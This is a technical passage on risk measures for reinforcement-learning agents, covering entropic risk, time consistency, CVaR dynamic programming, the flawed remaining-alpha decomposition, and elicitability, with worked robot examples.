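Today's risk of tomorrow's risk is therefore

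rho_t(rho_{t+1}(Z)) = (1/theta) log E_t[E_{t+1}[exp(theta Z)]] = (1/theta) log E_t[exp(theta Z)] = rho_t(Z).

The middle step uses the fact that the average of tomorrow's averages is today's average. The one-in-a-thousand loss of 500 has an entropic risk of about 13.8 at theta = 0.01, whether we compute it in one step or three.

With discounting, where each step counts gamma times as much as the one before, an agent that keeps the same theta throughout will not be consistent. Hau and colleagues show that the agent must use theta × gamma^t at step t, so it becomes less cautious as the episode goes on. With gamma = 0.99, theta falls to about 37 percent of its original value after 100 steps. The best policy can then depend on the time as well as the state, even in a task that never ends.

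### The theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer

In 2009, Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved that entropic risk is essentially the only time-consistent measure that is law invariant, meaning that it depends only on the distribution of the total cost. Their theorem also requires the measure to be monotone and translation invariant, to assign zero risk to a cost of zero, and to assign positive risk to any cost that is sometimes positive and never negative. There must also be enough fresh randomness at each step. If the measure must be convex as well, only the entropic measures with theta between zero and infinity remain, including the mean at zero and the worst case at infinity. They worked with infinitely many steps, but Beiglböck and colleagues proved that two are enough.

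The six-cost example suggests why the theorem holds. The gamble with costs 20, −20 and −20 has the same CVaR as a sure cost of 0. But a coin toss between the gamble and a sure 0 has a CVaR of 5, while a coin toss between two sure zeros has a CVaR of 0.

A measure that is both law invariant and time consistent can't separate the two in this way. If the coin falls first, the two plans are equally risky in every situation tomorrow, so they must be equally risky today. Law invariance extends this to all plans with the same overall distributions, whenever the coin falls. Two equally risky gambles must therefore stay equally risky when the agent mixes each of them with the same third gamble. Economists call this the independence axiom. Together with continuity, it forces the risk into the form

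rho(Z) = u⁻¹(E[u(Z)])

for some increasing function u. Translation invariance then requires that shifting u sideways give the same result as stretching it and moving it up or down. Only linear and exponential functions have this property, and they give the mean and the entropic measure. (This sketch assumes that the agent uses the same measure at both steps, which the theorem does not.)

### A three-way conflict

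Positive homogeneity excludes most of what is left. Rescaling the costs in the entropic measure also rescales theta, so the measure could be homogeneous only if changing theta had no effect. But raising theta always raises the entropic risk of an uncertain cost, except at the two extremes. Only the mean and the worst case remain. A designer who wants a convex, translation-invariant measure anywhere between them has to give up law invariance, time consistency or positive homogeneity:

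| Measure | Law invariant | Time consistent | Positively homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes |
| Static CVaR | yes | no | yes |
| Static EVaR | yes | no | yes |
| Nested CVaR | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no |

Positive homogeneity is the easiest of the three to give up in principle, since the usual argument for it concerns a change of units, which the designer can handle by rescaling theta. In practice, entropic risk has other drawbacks. In *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017) object that even slight caution about moderate costs becomes extreme caution about large ones, and they warn of numerical problems. At theta = 0.001, a cost of 1,000,000 requires evaluating exp(1,000), which is too large for standard floating-point arithmetic, although programmers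 can avoid this by subtracting the largest cost first.

Nested CVaR is not law invariant because its value depends on when the agent learns about the total cost as well as on the distribution of that cost. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that a risk measure used over time should depend on this timing. They propose adapted law invariance, which requires equal risk only for plans that have the same cost distribution and reveal information about the cost in the same way. They prove that, under a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent measures with this property are exactly those that repeatedly apply a law-invariant measure to the next step's distribution. If the whole measure is coherent, Kusuoka's theorem applies to each one-step measure.

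Whether the timing of information should matter depends on who is judging the risk. Artzner and colleagues describe two plans with eight equally likely outcomes. Converted to costs, each plan costs 5 in two of the outcomes and saves 13 in the other six, so at alpha = 3/8 both have a CVaR of −1. In one plan, both bad outcomes follow the same first move, and the CVaR rises to 5 after that move. In the other, one bad outcome follows each first move, and the CVaR stays at −1. An owner who must satisfy an inspector after the first move has good reason to treat the plans differently, but someone who sees only the final cost does not.

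Dropping translation invariance also resolves the conflict. Bensaid, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Law-invariant BSDEs and dynamic risk measures*, recover Kupper and Schachermayer's result in continuous time and find that many more measures qualify without this axiom. These measures have the form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]), where u may also change over time. For costs that are never negative, a simple example is the root mean square, √E[Z²], which is law invariant, time consistent, convex and positively homogeneous. It gives the crossing a risk of 50 and the detour a risk of 10, so the robot takes the detour. But if the robot has already incurred costs of 1,000, the risk of the total cost is about 1,006 for the crossing and 1,010 for the detour, so it crosses. The agent therefore has to keep track of its past costs, and these can lead it to choose the riskier route.

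### The case for consistency

An agent that keeps recalculating a static CVaR can pay to reverse its own decisions. The plan with six equally likely costs has a CVaR of 5 today. A trader offers to take over all the plan's costs and savings for a payment of 3, and the agent accepts because 3 is less than 5. Tomorrow, the plan will have a CVaR of 0 in either branch. The trader then offers to return the plan and pay the agent 0.5, and the agent accepts. It now has the plan it started with and is 2.5 worse off in all six outcomes.

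A robot may never meet such a trader, but it can do the same thing to itself by preparing for a plan and then abandoning it. Time inconsistency also makes the robot's risk figures unreliable. In the call-out example, an inspector with a CVaR limit of 7 would approve the morning plan, which has a CVaR of 5. But if the robot recalculates after a call-out, it takes the detour, and the policy it actually follows has a CVaR of 10, which is over the limit.

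Time consistency matters most for controllers that replan at every step, such as the model predictive controllers that Singh and colleagues study. They list three kinds of irrational behavior that inconsistent measures can cause. A controller may deliberately incur losses, classify a state as dangerous even though every possible outcome is favorable, or accept a plan as meeting a risk limit that the plan is certain to break. Static CVaR can produce the false alarm about a state, as the six costs show, but it can't falsely approve a fixed plan. Singh and colleagues add that it is reasonable to require consistency of a designed machine, even if people don't behave consistently themselves.

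### Commitment in place of consistency

The agent loses money to the trader only because it reconsiders. If the designer fixes the policy at the start and the agent keeps to it, the agent will reject the trader's second offer, and the CVaR it computed in the morning will apply to the policy it actually follows. Haskell and colleagues report the argument that committed policies are easier to specify and closer to how people judge whether a final outcome is acceptable. An overseer who answers for the total harm done in a year can understand "the average over the worst 5 percent of years."

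Majumdar and Pavone, who favor nested risk measures, concede that they are harder to interpret than a single measure of the total cost, and leave open whether this can be avoided. For example, a one-in-a-thousand loss of 500 can have a nested CVaR of 500, even though the average loss over the worst tenth of episodes is 5. The nested value is still useful as a safeguard against an inaccurate simulator, but an overseer cannot use it to judge how much harm to expect.

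Commitment has a drawback too, because after a call-out the committed robot crosses the rubble even though the CVaR of doing so is now 100. When the robot made its plan in the morning, the worst 5 percent of days were the days with a call-out, so minimizing CVaR meant minimizing the mean cost of a call-out. The same happens whenever all of the possible harm lies in a branch with a probability of alpha or less. In that branch, a committed CVaR agent is risk-neutral, although most designers would want it to be careful in a rare emergency.

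The designer can avoid this by starting the episode at the call-out, which makes the robot take the detour. But then the robot's choice depends on where the designer draws the episode's boundary, much as the nested value depends on the length of a step. That boundary is obvious for a delivery robot that makes one trip at a time, but not for a robot on permanent standby.

Commitment also requires that nothing make the agent replan halfway. A committed agent can still respond to what it observes if its policy tracks the costs so far or the current risk level, as algorithms for some static measures do. In the call-out example, this level rises from alpha = 0.05 in the morning to alpha = 1 after the call-out. But if the agent discovers that its model was wrong, the old plan may be worthless, and the agent needs a rule for making a new one.

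A static measure with commitment therefore suits an agent with clearly bounded episodes, a policy that stays fixed while it runs, and an overseer who cares about the total. If the agent replans as it goes, or must be careful within rare emergencies, a time-consistent measure is safer, provided the designer checks how the measure treats long chains of unlikely events.

### Tasks without an end

Some agents, such as one that balances a power grid, have no final step. A static measure has no total cost to apply to, and a nested one has no final step to work back from. Discounting is the usual remedy, but it makes the distant future irrelevant. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that even if each step counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, costs have almost no weight after 6,000 steps.

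The paper argues that an agent in such a task must be able to calculate its risk from a finite memory and must keep responding to new observations. A static measure with a fixed end ignores everything after that point, and one without an end would require infinite memory. The argument against nested measures is much weaker, because it wrongly assumes that time consistency prevents new observations from changing which of two plans is riskier. Time consistency rules out only changes that would happen whatever the agent observed. The mean is a nested measure too, and agents that minimize it revise their plans all the time.

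An ergodic risk measure is one that the agent can calculate accurately from a recent, finite stretch of its history, and it does not have to be time consistent. The main example is the long-run average of the CVaR of each step's cost:

long-run risk = the limit, as h grows, of (1/h) × (CVaR(c_1) + ... + CVaR(c_h)).

In a small experiment, an agent could stay in a red world, where each step cost about 0.7, or a blue one, where each step cost about 0.2 or 1.0 with equal probability. The blue world has a lower mean cost but a higher CVaR at small alpha. The agent learned to stay in the blue world while alpha was 0.9, and moved to the red one after alpha dropped to 0.1 at step 50,000. In another test, the costs changed twice, and the agent again found the world with the better CVaR. Both tests show that the method can adapt, but neither involved danger that builds up over time. The CVaR of single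 steps is the same whether a hundred bad steps are consecutive or scattered, although only the consecutive ones may drain a battery or exhaust a hospital's supplies.

The long-run average also has a more serious limitation for safety-critical agents. To make it independent of the starting point, the paper assumes either that the agent can get from any state to any other, or that each policy eventually settles into one set of states that it keeps revisiting. A destroyed robot can't return to work, which violates the first assumption. The second can then hold only if every policy eventually destroys the robot. In that case all policies have the same long-run risk, whether the chance of destruction is one in ten per step or one in a million, so the measure is useless for choosing between them.

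## Which risk measures can be optimized exactly over many steps

An agent with a nested risk measure can plan step by step, working back from the end of the episode. Static measures usually don't allow this, except for the mean and the entropic measure. Static CVaR becomes manageable if the agent also keeps track of its accumulated loss. From 2015 to 2023, many researchers used a method for static CVaR that requires less computation and that they believed to be exact, but it can make a policy look much safer than it is.

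### Working back from the end

Dynamic programming finds the best policy by solving the last step first. Let V_t(x) be the lowest mean cost that the agent can achieve from state x at step t to the end. Once the agent knows these values for step t + 1, it can calculate them for step t:

V_t(x) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of c(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) V_{t+1}(x′).

Here c(x, a) is the cost of the step, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability of moving to state x′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. This is the Bellman equation. Using it, the agent doesn't have to evaluate every policy separately. On a grid with 100 cells, four moves and 50 steps, there are 4^5,000 policies, but the agent only has to evaluate 50 × 100 × 4 = 20,000 combinations of step, cell and move.

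The method works for the mean because lowering the mean cost from one possible next state lowers the overall mean, whatever happens in the other states. The agent can also ignore the costs it has already incurred, because they add the same amount to every option. The best action therefore depends only on the current state and the step number.

### The entropic recursion

The static entropic measure equals its nested version, because it is time consistent, so it has a Bellman equation too:

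V_t(x) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of c(x, a) + (1/theta) log Σ P(x′ | x, a) exp(theta V_{t+1}(x′)).

The exponential turns sums into products, so a past cost of c multiplies every option's value by exp(theta c), and past costs again don't change how the options rank.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) describes an algorithm by Vivek Borkar that lets an agent without a model learn these values from experience. After each step, the agent moves exp(theta × estimate) a small fraction of the way towards its newly observed value. With theta = 0.01 and a fraction of 0.01, a single loss of 500 raises an estimate of 0 to about 91, whereas the ordinary update for the mean would raise it to 5.

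Discounting complicates the recursion. If each step counts gamma times as much as the one before, the total cost is c_0 + gamma Z_1, where Z_1 is the remaining cost as valued at step 1. Inside the exponential, theta multiplies gamma Z_1, which has the same effect as theta × gamma multiplying Z_1. Therefore

rho_theta(c_0 + gamma Z_1) = c_0 + gamma rho_(theta gamma)(Z_1).

The agent must therefore multiply theta by gamma at every step. Suppose gamma is 0.99, theta starts at 0.01, and the rescue robot may face its usual choice at any step. It can take the detour and lose 10, or cross the rubble with a 1 percent chance of losing 500. The best policy is to take the detour through step 135 and cross from step 136 onwards, even though the rubble is no safer. A designer who keeps theta fixed avoids this odd behavior, but the agent then optimizes a nested measure instead of the static one.

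### Why tracking whole distributions does not help

In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the whole distribution of its remaining cost in every state, not just the mean. It might seem that such an agent could optimize any risk measure by choosing, in every state, the action whose distribution has the lowest risk. Marthe and colleagues prove that this fails for almost all measures. In tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the mean and the entropic measures are the only continuous measures of the total cost that the agent can always optimize in this way. (Their result includes the risk-seeking entropic measures, and any measure that ranks policies in the same order as one of these counts as the same.)

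The proof starts from two properties of the mean that make dynamic programming work. If one distribution is less risky than another, it must stay less risky when both are mixed with the same third distribution, and when the same constant cost is added to both. The first condition is the independence axiom. By the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, it reduces the candidates to averages of some function of the cost. The second condition then leaves only linear and exponential functions.

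VaR is not continuous in the sense the theorem requires, but an example shows that it violates the mixing condition. Suppose alpha is 0.05 and a robot can either take a certain loss of 10 or accept a 4 percent chance of losing 500. The VaRs are 10 and 0, so the robot gambles. Now suppose this choice arises in only half of all episodes, and the other half carry a 7 percent chance of losing 500. The overall chance of losing 500 is then 5.5 percent if the robot gambles and 3.5 percent if it takes the certain loss. The overall VaRs are 500 and 10, so the certain loss is now the better choice, which means the right action in one state depends on what can go wrong in another.

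These results concern the search for the best policy. Evaluating a policy that is already fixed is easier. An agent can calculate the variance of its total cost exactly, for example, by passing the mean and the mean square back together. It can also approximate the CVaR of a fixed policy by storing each distribution as N equally weighted points. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error is at most

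(1/alpha) × (number of steps) × (range of the total)/(2N).

For 70 steps that each pay 0 or 1, with alpha = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the bound is 24.5, which is a weak guarantee for a total between 0 and 70. In their experiment with these numbers, the error grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound does, but was several times smaller.

### Static CVaR with a running budget

Rockafellar and Uryasev wrote CVaR as a minimum:

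CVaR(Z) = the smallest value, over all numbers eta, of eta + (1/alpha) E[max(Z − eta, 0)].

Raising eta by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and decreases the second by P(Z > eta)/alpha times that amount. This reduces their sum as long as the cost Z exceeds eta with probability above alpha, so the best eta is the VaR.

To find the policy with the lowest CVaR, the agent must search over both policies and eta. Both searches are minimizations, so their order does not matter. For each value of eta, the agent can find the policy that minimizes E[max(Z − eta, 0)], and then compare the results.

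With eta fixed, the agent minimizes a mean, but the mean of an amount that depends on the total cost of the episode. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 how to handle this by adding the cost so far to the state. An equivalent method is to give the agent a budget b that starts at eta and shrinks with every cost. At the end the agent is charged only for what it has overspent:

V_end(x, b) = max(−b, 0)

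V_t(x, b) = the smallest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(x′ | x, a) V_{t+1}(x′, b − c(x, a)).

Suppose the rescue robot reaches the rubble with 10 left in its budget. The detour would stay within budget and the crossing would overspend by 0.01 × 490 = 4.9 on average, so the robot takes the detour. With nothing left, the detour would overspend by 10 and the crossing by 5 on average, so it crosses. It switches to crossing when less than about 5 is left. A robot that minimizes static CVaR thus takes more risk after an expensive start, because it is already in the tail, where only the mean matters.

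The main drawback is the size of the calculation. The budget can take any value and may have no natural limits. For the grid with 100 cells, budgets from −1,000 to 1,000 in steps of 0.1 require about two million values per step instead of 100. A computer can handle that, but Marthe and colleagues note that such algorithms require much more computation in practice than ordinary dynamic programming.

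Rounding the costs can be safe if the designer rounds up. Rounding every cost up to the next 0.1 overstates the total over 50 steps by at most 5. The calculated CVaR is then never below the true CVaR of the resulting policy, and that true CVaR is within 5 of the lowest achievable.

Adding the running total to the state also makes it useful again to learn whole return distributions. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) combine this total, which they call "stock", with distributional reinforcement learning. They show that the combination can optimize objectives that neither technique can optimize alone. With discounting, the agent divides the stock by gamma after every step. For example, if gamma is 0.99, a remaining budget of 6 becomes about 6.06 at the next step, because later costs count for less.

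Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural network agent on this principle and tested it on small grid worlds and the video game Pong. In Pong, the same trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on the initial stock they gave it. These tests are modest. The exact guarantees also do not extend to neural networks, which only approximate the values.

### The remaining-alpha method

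In 2015 Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed a method for static CVaR that tracks how much more the imaginary opponent may increase the probability of a path, instead of tracking the budget. At alpha = 0.05, the opponent may multiply the probability of any path by up to 20. If the opponent doubles the probability of reaching some state, it may multiply the probability of any path from there by up to 10, so the remaining alpha in that state is 0.1.

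Let p_s be the true probability that the next state is s, and q_s the probability after the opponent's distortion. For a fixed policy,

CVaR_alpha(Z) = the largest value, over all permitted q, of Σ q_s CVaR_(alpha q_s/p_s)(Z given s).

Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved this formula, and Chow and his coauthors used it for planning. Their agent tracks the remaining alpha and, for every state and every remaining alpha, picks the action with the lowest CVaR. Alpha always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of values works for every problem, whereas a budget needs a new range each time. The method also seemed to produce the best policies for all starting values of alpha at once. Its inventors and several later authors argued that it would find the best policy if the grid was fine enough.

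Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no grid is fine enough. In their counterexample, alpha is 0.5 and a robot is equally likely to start at either of two places, here called the yard and the site. Negative costs are savings.

- In the yard, the robot has no choice and saves 10.
- On the site, it can pass, at a cost of 0, or gamble, which costs 50 with probability 0.4 and saves 100 with probability 0.6.

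If the robot passes, the worst half of its episodes are those on the site, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of a loss of 50 with probability 0.2 and a saving of 10 with probability 0.3, so its CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. The lowest achievable CVaR is therefore 0.

The remaining-alpha method gives −4. At alpha = 0.5, the opponent can give the site any probability q from 0 to 1, and the remaining alpha there is then also q. The table shows the formula's value for each action at several choices of q.

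| Distorted probability of the site | Gamble | Pass | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | 14 | −6 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Highest over all q | 14 | 0 | −4 |

In the real problem, the robot fixes its policy and the opponent then picks the worst q for that policy. The robot can hold the result to 0 by passing. The method reverses this order by letting the robot choose an action after seeing q. The robot then gambles when q is high and passes when q is low, so the opponent can raise the result no higher than −4. This replaces the minimum of a maximum with the maximum of a minimum, which is never higher and often lower. The Rockafellar and Uryasev formula avoids this problem because it involves two minima, which can be swapped without changing the result.

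Another example by Hau and colleagues shows that the method can also choose the wrong policy. Alpha is again 0.5, both places are equally likely, and the yard now saves 200. On the site the robot has three options:

- pass, at a cost of 0
- a small gamble, which costs 100 or saves 400 with equal probability
- a large gamble, which costs 600 with probability 0.25 and otherwise saves 600.

The small gamble is best, with a CVaR of −50, but the method does not select it at any alpha. It chooses between passing and the large gamble, which both have a CVaR of 0, and gives the result as −100. Hau and colleagues prove that the loss from choosing the wrong policy can be arbitrarily large, and that such failures can occur at any alpha between 0 and 1.

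They think the error went unnoticed because the formula does work for evaluating a fixed policy. By 2023 it had spread widely:

- Stanko and Macek (2019) had published a faster version.
- Chapman and colleagues (2019) had used it to analyze the safety of control systems, and Jin and colleagues (2019) to plan the motion of automated vehicles among human drivers.
- Rigter and colleagues (2021) had extended it to agents that are uncertain about their model.
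- Ding and Feinberg (2022 and 2023) had published further claims that it was optimal.

Ni and Lai (2022) proposed a similar method for entropic value at risk (EVaR), but it fails even for a fixed policy. For a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability and alpha = 0.75, the EVaR is about 0.86, but their formula gives 0.67, which is the CVaR. Hau and colleagues derive a correct formula for fixed policies but find that it also fails when used for planning. The agent can optimize EVaR without this formula by running the entropic recursion for many values of theta, adding log(1/alpha)/theta to each result and keeping the lowest.

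### Where the error comes from

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to policies whose actions depend on the remaining alpha. Under the method's policy in the three-option example, the robot passes on the site if the remaining alpha is at most 0.5 and takes the large gamble if it is higher. When the robot actually reaches the site, the remaining alpha is 0.5, so it passes. The worst half of its episodes are then those that reach the site, which corresponds to an opponent who doubles the site's probability from 0.5 to 1.

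But doubling that probability would raise the remaining alpha on the site to 1, where the policy prescribes the large gamble, which saves 300 on average. In the calculation, the doubling therefore does the robot no harm. The worst case found is an opponent who changes nothing, which gives −100, the average of 0 on the site and −200 in the yard. The action that the robot will actually take is never evaluated under the distortion that would hurt it most.

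Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value is correct exactly when the opponent's worst distortion of the whole episode can be split into permitted distortions of single steps without changing any of the policy's actions. This holds for every policy that ignores the remaining alpha and for some that use it. For instance, the method would correctly evaluate a policy that takes the small gamble when the remaining alpha is at least 0.5 and passes otherwise. That policy is optimal here, but the method selects the false value of −100 over the policy's correct value of −50.

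They also prove that the hope of one policy for all values of alpha was mistaken. The same example shows why:

| Alpha at the start | CVaR, pass | CVaR, small gamble | CVaR, large gamble | Remaining alpha on the site under the best option | Best eta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0.5 | −200 |
| 0.75 | −67 | −100 | −133 | 0.5 | −600 |

Each of the three starting alphas requires a different option, but the remaining alpha on the site is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the remaining alpha therefore acts the same way in all three, however the designer computes the policy.

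Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each alpha instead, and say that methods based on the cost so far have to do the same. With exact dynamic programming, though, those methods can cover every alpha at once, because the budget calculation does not use alpha until the agent chooses eta. The last column of the table shows that the starting budget distinguishes all three cases.

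### Why VaR escapes

The remaining-alpha method does work for VaR. Keeping VaR below z means keeping the probability of a cost above z to at most alpha. The agent can set a different limit on this probability for each possible next state, as long as the average of these limits, weighted by the states' probabilities, is at most alpha. For example, if a robot is equally likely to find firm or loose ground, it can meet an overall limit of 5 percent by allowing a 2 percent chance of failure on firm ground and 8 percent on loose ground.

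With CVaR, an opponent divides the allowance to make the result as bad as possible, whereas with VaR the agent divides it to make the result as good as possible. Under VaR, choosing the shares and choosing the policy are therefore both minimizations, and their order does not matter. Hau and colleagues prove that the resulting recursion is exact. They also correct an earlier version by Li and colleagues (2022), who confused two definitions that differ when several values qualify as the quantile.

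| Static measure | What the agent must track besides its state and the step number |
|---|---|
| Mean | nothing |
| Worst case | nothing |
| Entropic | nothing |
| EVaR | nothing, but it needs a separate plan for each theta |
| VaR | the remaining alpha or the cost so far |
| CVaR | the cost so far |

### Errors that make a policy look safer

Godbout and Durand prove that the risk calculated by the remaining-alpha method is never higher than the true CVaR of the policy it returns, so any error is an underestimate. With 200 added to every cost in the example with three options, the method gives a risk of 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 200. An inspector applying a safety limit of 120 to that figure would approve the policy, although no policy can achieve a CVaR below 150.

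Planning makes such errors worse, because an agent that compares many policies by their calculated risk tends to select those whose risk is most underestimated. A designer who knows that a method is approximate can leave a safety margin or make the method overestimate risk, for example by rounding costs up. Users of the remaining-alpha method had what appeared to be a proof that no margin was necessary.

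Godbout and Durand still see practical value in the method because it is much easier to compute. If designers use it, they should treat its output only as a candidate policy and discard the accompanying risk figure. They can then run the policy in a simulator and average the worst fraction alpha of the total costs. In the example, a few hundred episodes would show that the worst half of them save nothing. This check needs far more episodes when alpha is very small, but it does not depend on the faulty formula.

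### Learning the same objectives from samples

Exact planning requires a model, which a learning agent has to estimate. Mortensen and Talebi study how many samples this takes for a family of measures that generalizes the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

rho(Z) = the smallest value, over all numbers eta, of eta + E[l(Z − eta)],

where l is a convex, nondecreasing loss function with l(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if it has a kink there, slopes on either side of 1). Different loss functions give familiar measures:

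| Measure | l(t) |
|---|---|
| Mean | t |
| CVaR | max(t, 0)/alpha |
| Entropic | (exp(theta t) − 1)/theta |
| Mean plus half the variance, made monotone | t + t²/2 if t ≥ −1, otherwise −1/2 |
| Worst case | 0 if t ≤ 0, otherwise infinite |

The fourth measure equals the mean plus half the variance as long as no cost is more than 1 below the mean. Beyond that point the loss function is flat, so the agent has no incentive to waste fuel in lucky outcomes. The running budget works for the static version of any measure in the family with a finite loss function, because the search over eta is always a minimization.

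Mortensen and Talebi analyze the nested versions, with discounting and a simulator the agent can query in any state. They prove that learning to a given accuracy takes a bounded number of samples if the loss function is finite everywhere. The worst case is impossible to learn because its loss function takes an infinite value, and this impossibility extends to static measures.

For nested CVaR, the best known guarantee grows with the fourth power of the effective length of the episode, 1/(1 − gamma), so doubling the length multiplies the sufficient number of samples by 16. For the entropic measure, Mortensen and Talebi's bound contains the factor

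(exp(theta/(1 − gamma)) − 1)²,

for rewards between 0 and 1 per step. At theta = 0.1 and an effective length of 100, doubling the length multiplies this factor by about 485 million. Better algorithms cannot remove the problem, because an earlier lower bound for the entropic measure also grows exponentially with the length. The measure that is easiest to plan with can therefore be the hardest to learn, unless theta is small relative to the length of the task.

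Other nested measures can have the same difficulty. Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a measure designed for easy estimation, in which the agent draws N possible next states, takes the highest of their N risks, and averages that maximum over many draws. Their algorithm handles very large state spaces, but the bound on its total excess risk during learning contains the factor N^(H − 1), where H is the number of steps. With N = 2 and H = 10, the factor is 512. Because the bound on the total grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the bound on the average per episode shrinks only as one over that square root. Offsetting the factor of 512 therefore takes 512², or about 260,000, times as many episodes.

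## Elicitability: whether a risk estimate can be checked against outcomes

After an episode, an agent can compare its predicted cost with the actual cost, but it cannot check a risk estimate as directly, because risk is a property of the whole distribution of costs and each episode gives only one draw from it. For example, an agent might estimate a CVaR of 100 for policy B, which crosses the rubble. The next crossing will cost either 0 or 500, and neither result shows whether 100 was right. Some risk measures are elicitable, meaning that there is a penalty, calculated from single draws, whose average is lowest for the correct estimate.

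### Scoring an estimate

A scoring function S(x, z) is the penalty for reporting x when the cost turns out to be z. It is strictly consistent for a risk measure if, for every distribution of Z under consideration, the expected penalty E[S(x, Z)] is lower when x is the true risk than for any other x. A risk measure is elicitable if it has such a scoring function.

The squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, because

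E[(x − Z)²] = Var[Z] + (x − E[Z])²,

and x affects only the last term. For VaR, the usual choice is the quantile loss:

S(x, z) = alpha (x − z) + max(z − x, 0).

Each unit by which x is too high costs alpha, and each unit by which it is too low costs 1 − alpha. At alpha = 0.05, underestimates are thus 19 times as expensive as overestimates. Raising x slightly adds alpha per unit to the expected penalty and removes P(Z > x) per unit, so the best x is the VaR. (If several values qualify as the quantile, they all score equally well.)

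The entropic measure is also elicitable. One suitable score is exp(theta(z − x)) − theta(z − x). Its average is lowest when E[exp(theta(Z − x))] = 1, and solving this for x gives the entropic risk.

The score used to check an estimate must suit the risk measure being estimated. If an auditor used squared error to judge CVaR estimates for policy B, an honest estimate of 100 would have an expected penalty of 11,500, while an estimate of 5, the mean, would have an expected penalty of 2,475. Ziegel describes a simulation by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting in which an unsuitable score ranked skilled forecasts below a forecast that nothing would change. Brehmer (2017) explains in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* that, under a strictly consistent score, forecasters who earn more for lower scores do best on average by reporting the value they actually believe.

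### Osband's condition

In a 1985 doctoral thesis, Kent Osband found that if an elicitable measure assigns the same risk t to two distributions, it must also assign risk t to any mixture of them.

The proof takes one line. Let the mixture use distribution P with probability w and distribution Q otherwise. Its expected score is

w E_P[S(x, Z)] + (1 − w) E_Q[S(x, Z)].

Both terms are lowest at x = t, so their sum is too, and t must be the risk of the mixture.

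CVaR violates this condition. Let alpha be 0.5 and compare a sure cost of 1 with a gamble that costs 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. The gamble's CVaR is (0.25 × 2)/0.5 = 1, the same as that of the sure cost. An equal mixture of the two costs 2 with probability 0.125, 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.375. Its worst half consists of all the 2s and enough of the 1s to fill the remaining 0.375, so its CVaR is (0.125 × 2 + 0.375 × 1)/0.5 = 1.25 rather than 1. Therefore, no scoring function for CVaR exists. Gneiting published this result in 2011, and it was an unwelcome surprise to people who had preferred CVaR to VaR because CVaR is coherent. Ziegel then proved that the mean is the only elicitable spectral measure. Majumdar and Pavone recommend the spectral measures for robots.

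Meeting Osband's condition is not enough to make a measure elicitable. The worst case meets it, since mixing two distributions with the same maximum leaves the maximum unchanged, but Ziegel shows that it is not elicitable either. Suppose a cost is L with probability p and otherwise 0. The report L must have a lower expected score than the report 0 for every positive p. Letting p shrink to zero, we get S(L, 0) ≤ S(0, 0). But when the cost is certain to be 0, the report 0 must have the lower score, so S(0, 0) < S(L, 0), which contradicts the first inequality.

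Osband's condition is also connected to time consistency. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow decides between the sure cost of 1 and the gamble. Tomorrow's CVaR will be 1 however the coin falls, but today's is 1.25, the same kind of mismatch as in the earlier example of six equally likely costs. According to Ziegel, Stefan Weber showed in 2006 that dynamic consistency is closely related to Osband's condition, and had already given an example in which CVaR violates the condition. Full time consistency requires more than Osband's condition, since VaR is elicitable but not time consistent.

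### Expectiles

Ziegel also asked whether any coherent, law-invariant measure is elicitable, and found that only the expectiles are. The expectile at level tau is the number x that satisfies

tau E[max(Z − x, 0)] = (1 − tau) E[max(x − Z, 0)].

The tau-expectile is the value x that minimizes the expected squared error between x and the cost, with weight tau when the cost is above x and weight 1 − tau when it is below. The expectile equals the mean at tau = 0.5 and is a coherent risk measure for tau of 0.5 or more.

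If a policy has a cost of L with probability p and otherwise 0, its expectile is the mean cost after multiplying the odds of the loss by tau/(1 − tau), which is 19 at tau = 0.95. Under policy B, this raises the odds of disaster from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 0.161, so the expectile is about 80.5 and the agent takes the detour. For a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the expectile is close to 19 times the expected cost, much like CVaR at alpha = 0.05.

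Like CVaR, an expectile can also be written as a worst-case mean, the mean under the least favorable allowed reweighting of the outcomes. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* reports that an expectile allows any reweighting whose largest multiplier is at most tau/(1 − tau) times its smallest. Every outcome therefore keeps some weight, whereas the worst case for CVaR gives no weight to outcomes outside the worst fraction alpha.

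Expectiles are not comonotone additive. Suppose one robot fails only in severe storms, which have probability 0.01, and another fails in severe and moderate storms, which have a combined probability of 0.05. Each failure causes a loss of 100. The first robot never fails without the second, so combining them provides no hedge.

| | First robot | Second robot | Sum of the two risks | Risk of the pair |
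|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile, tau = 0.95 | 16.1 | 50 | 66.1 | 60 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 120 |

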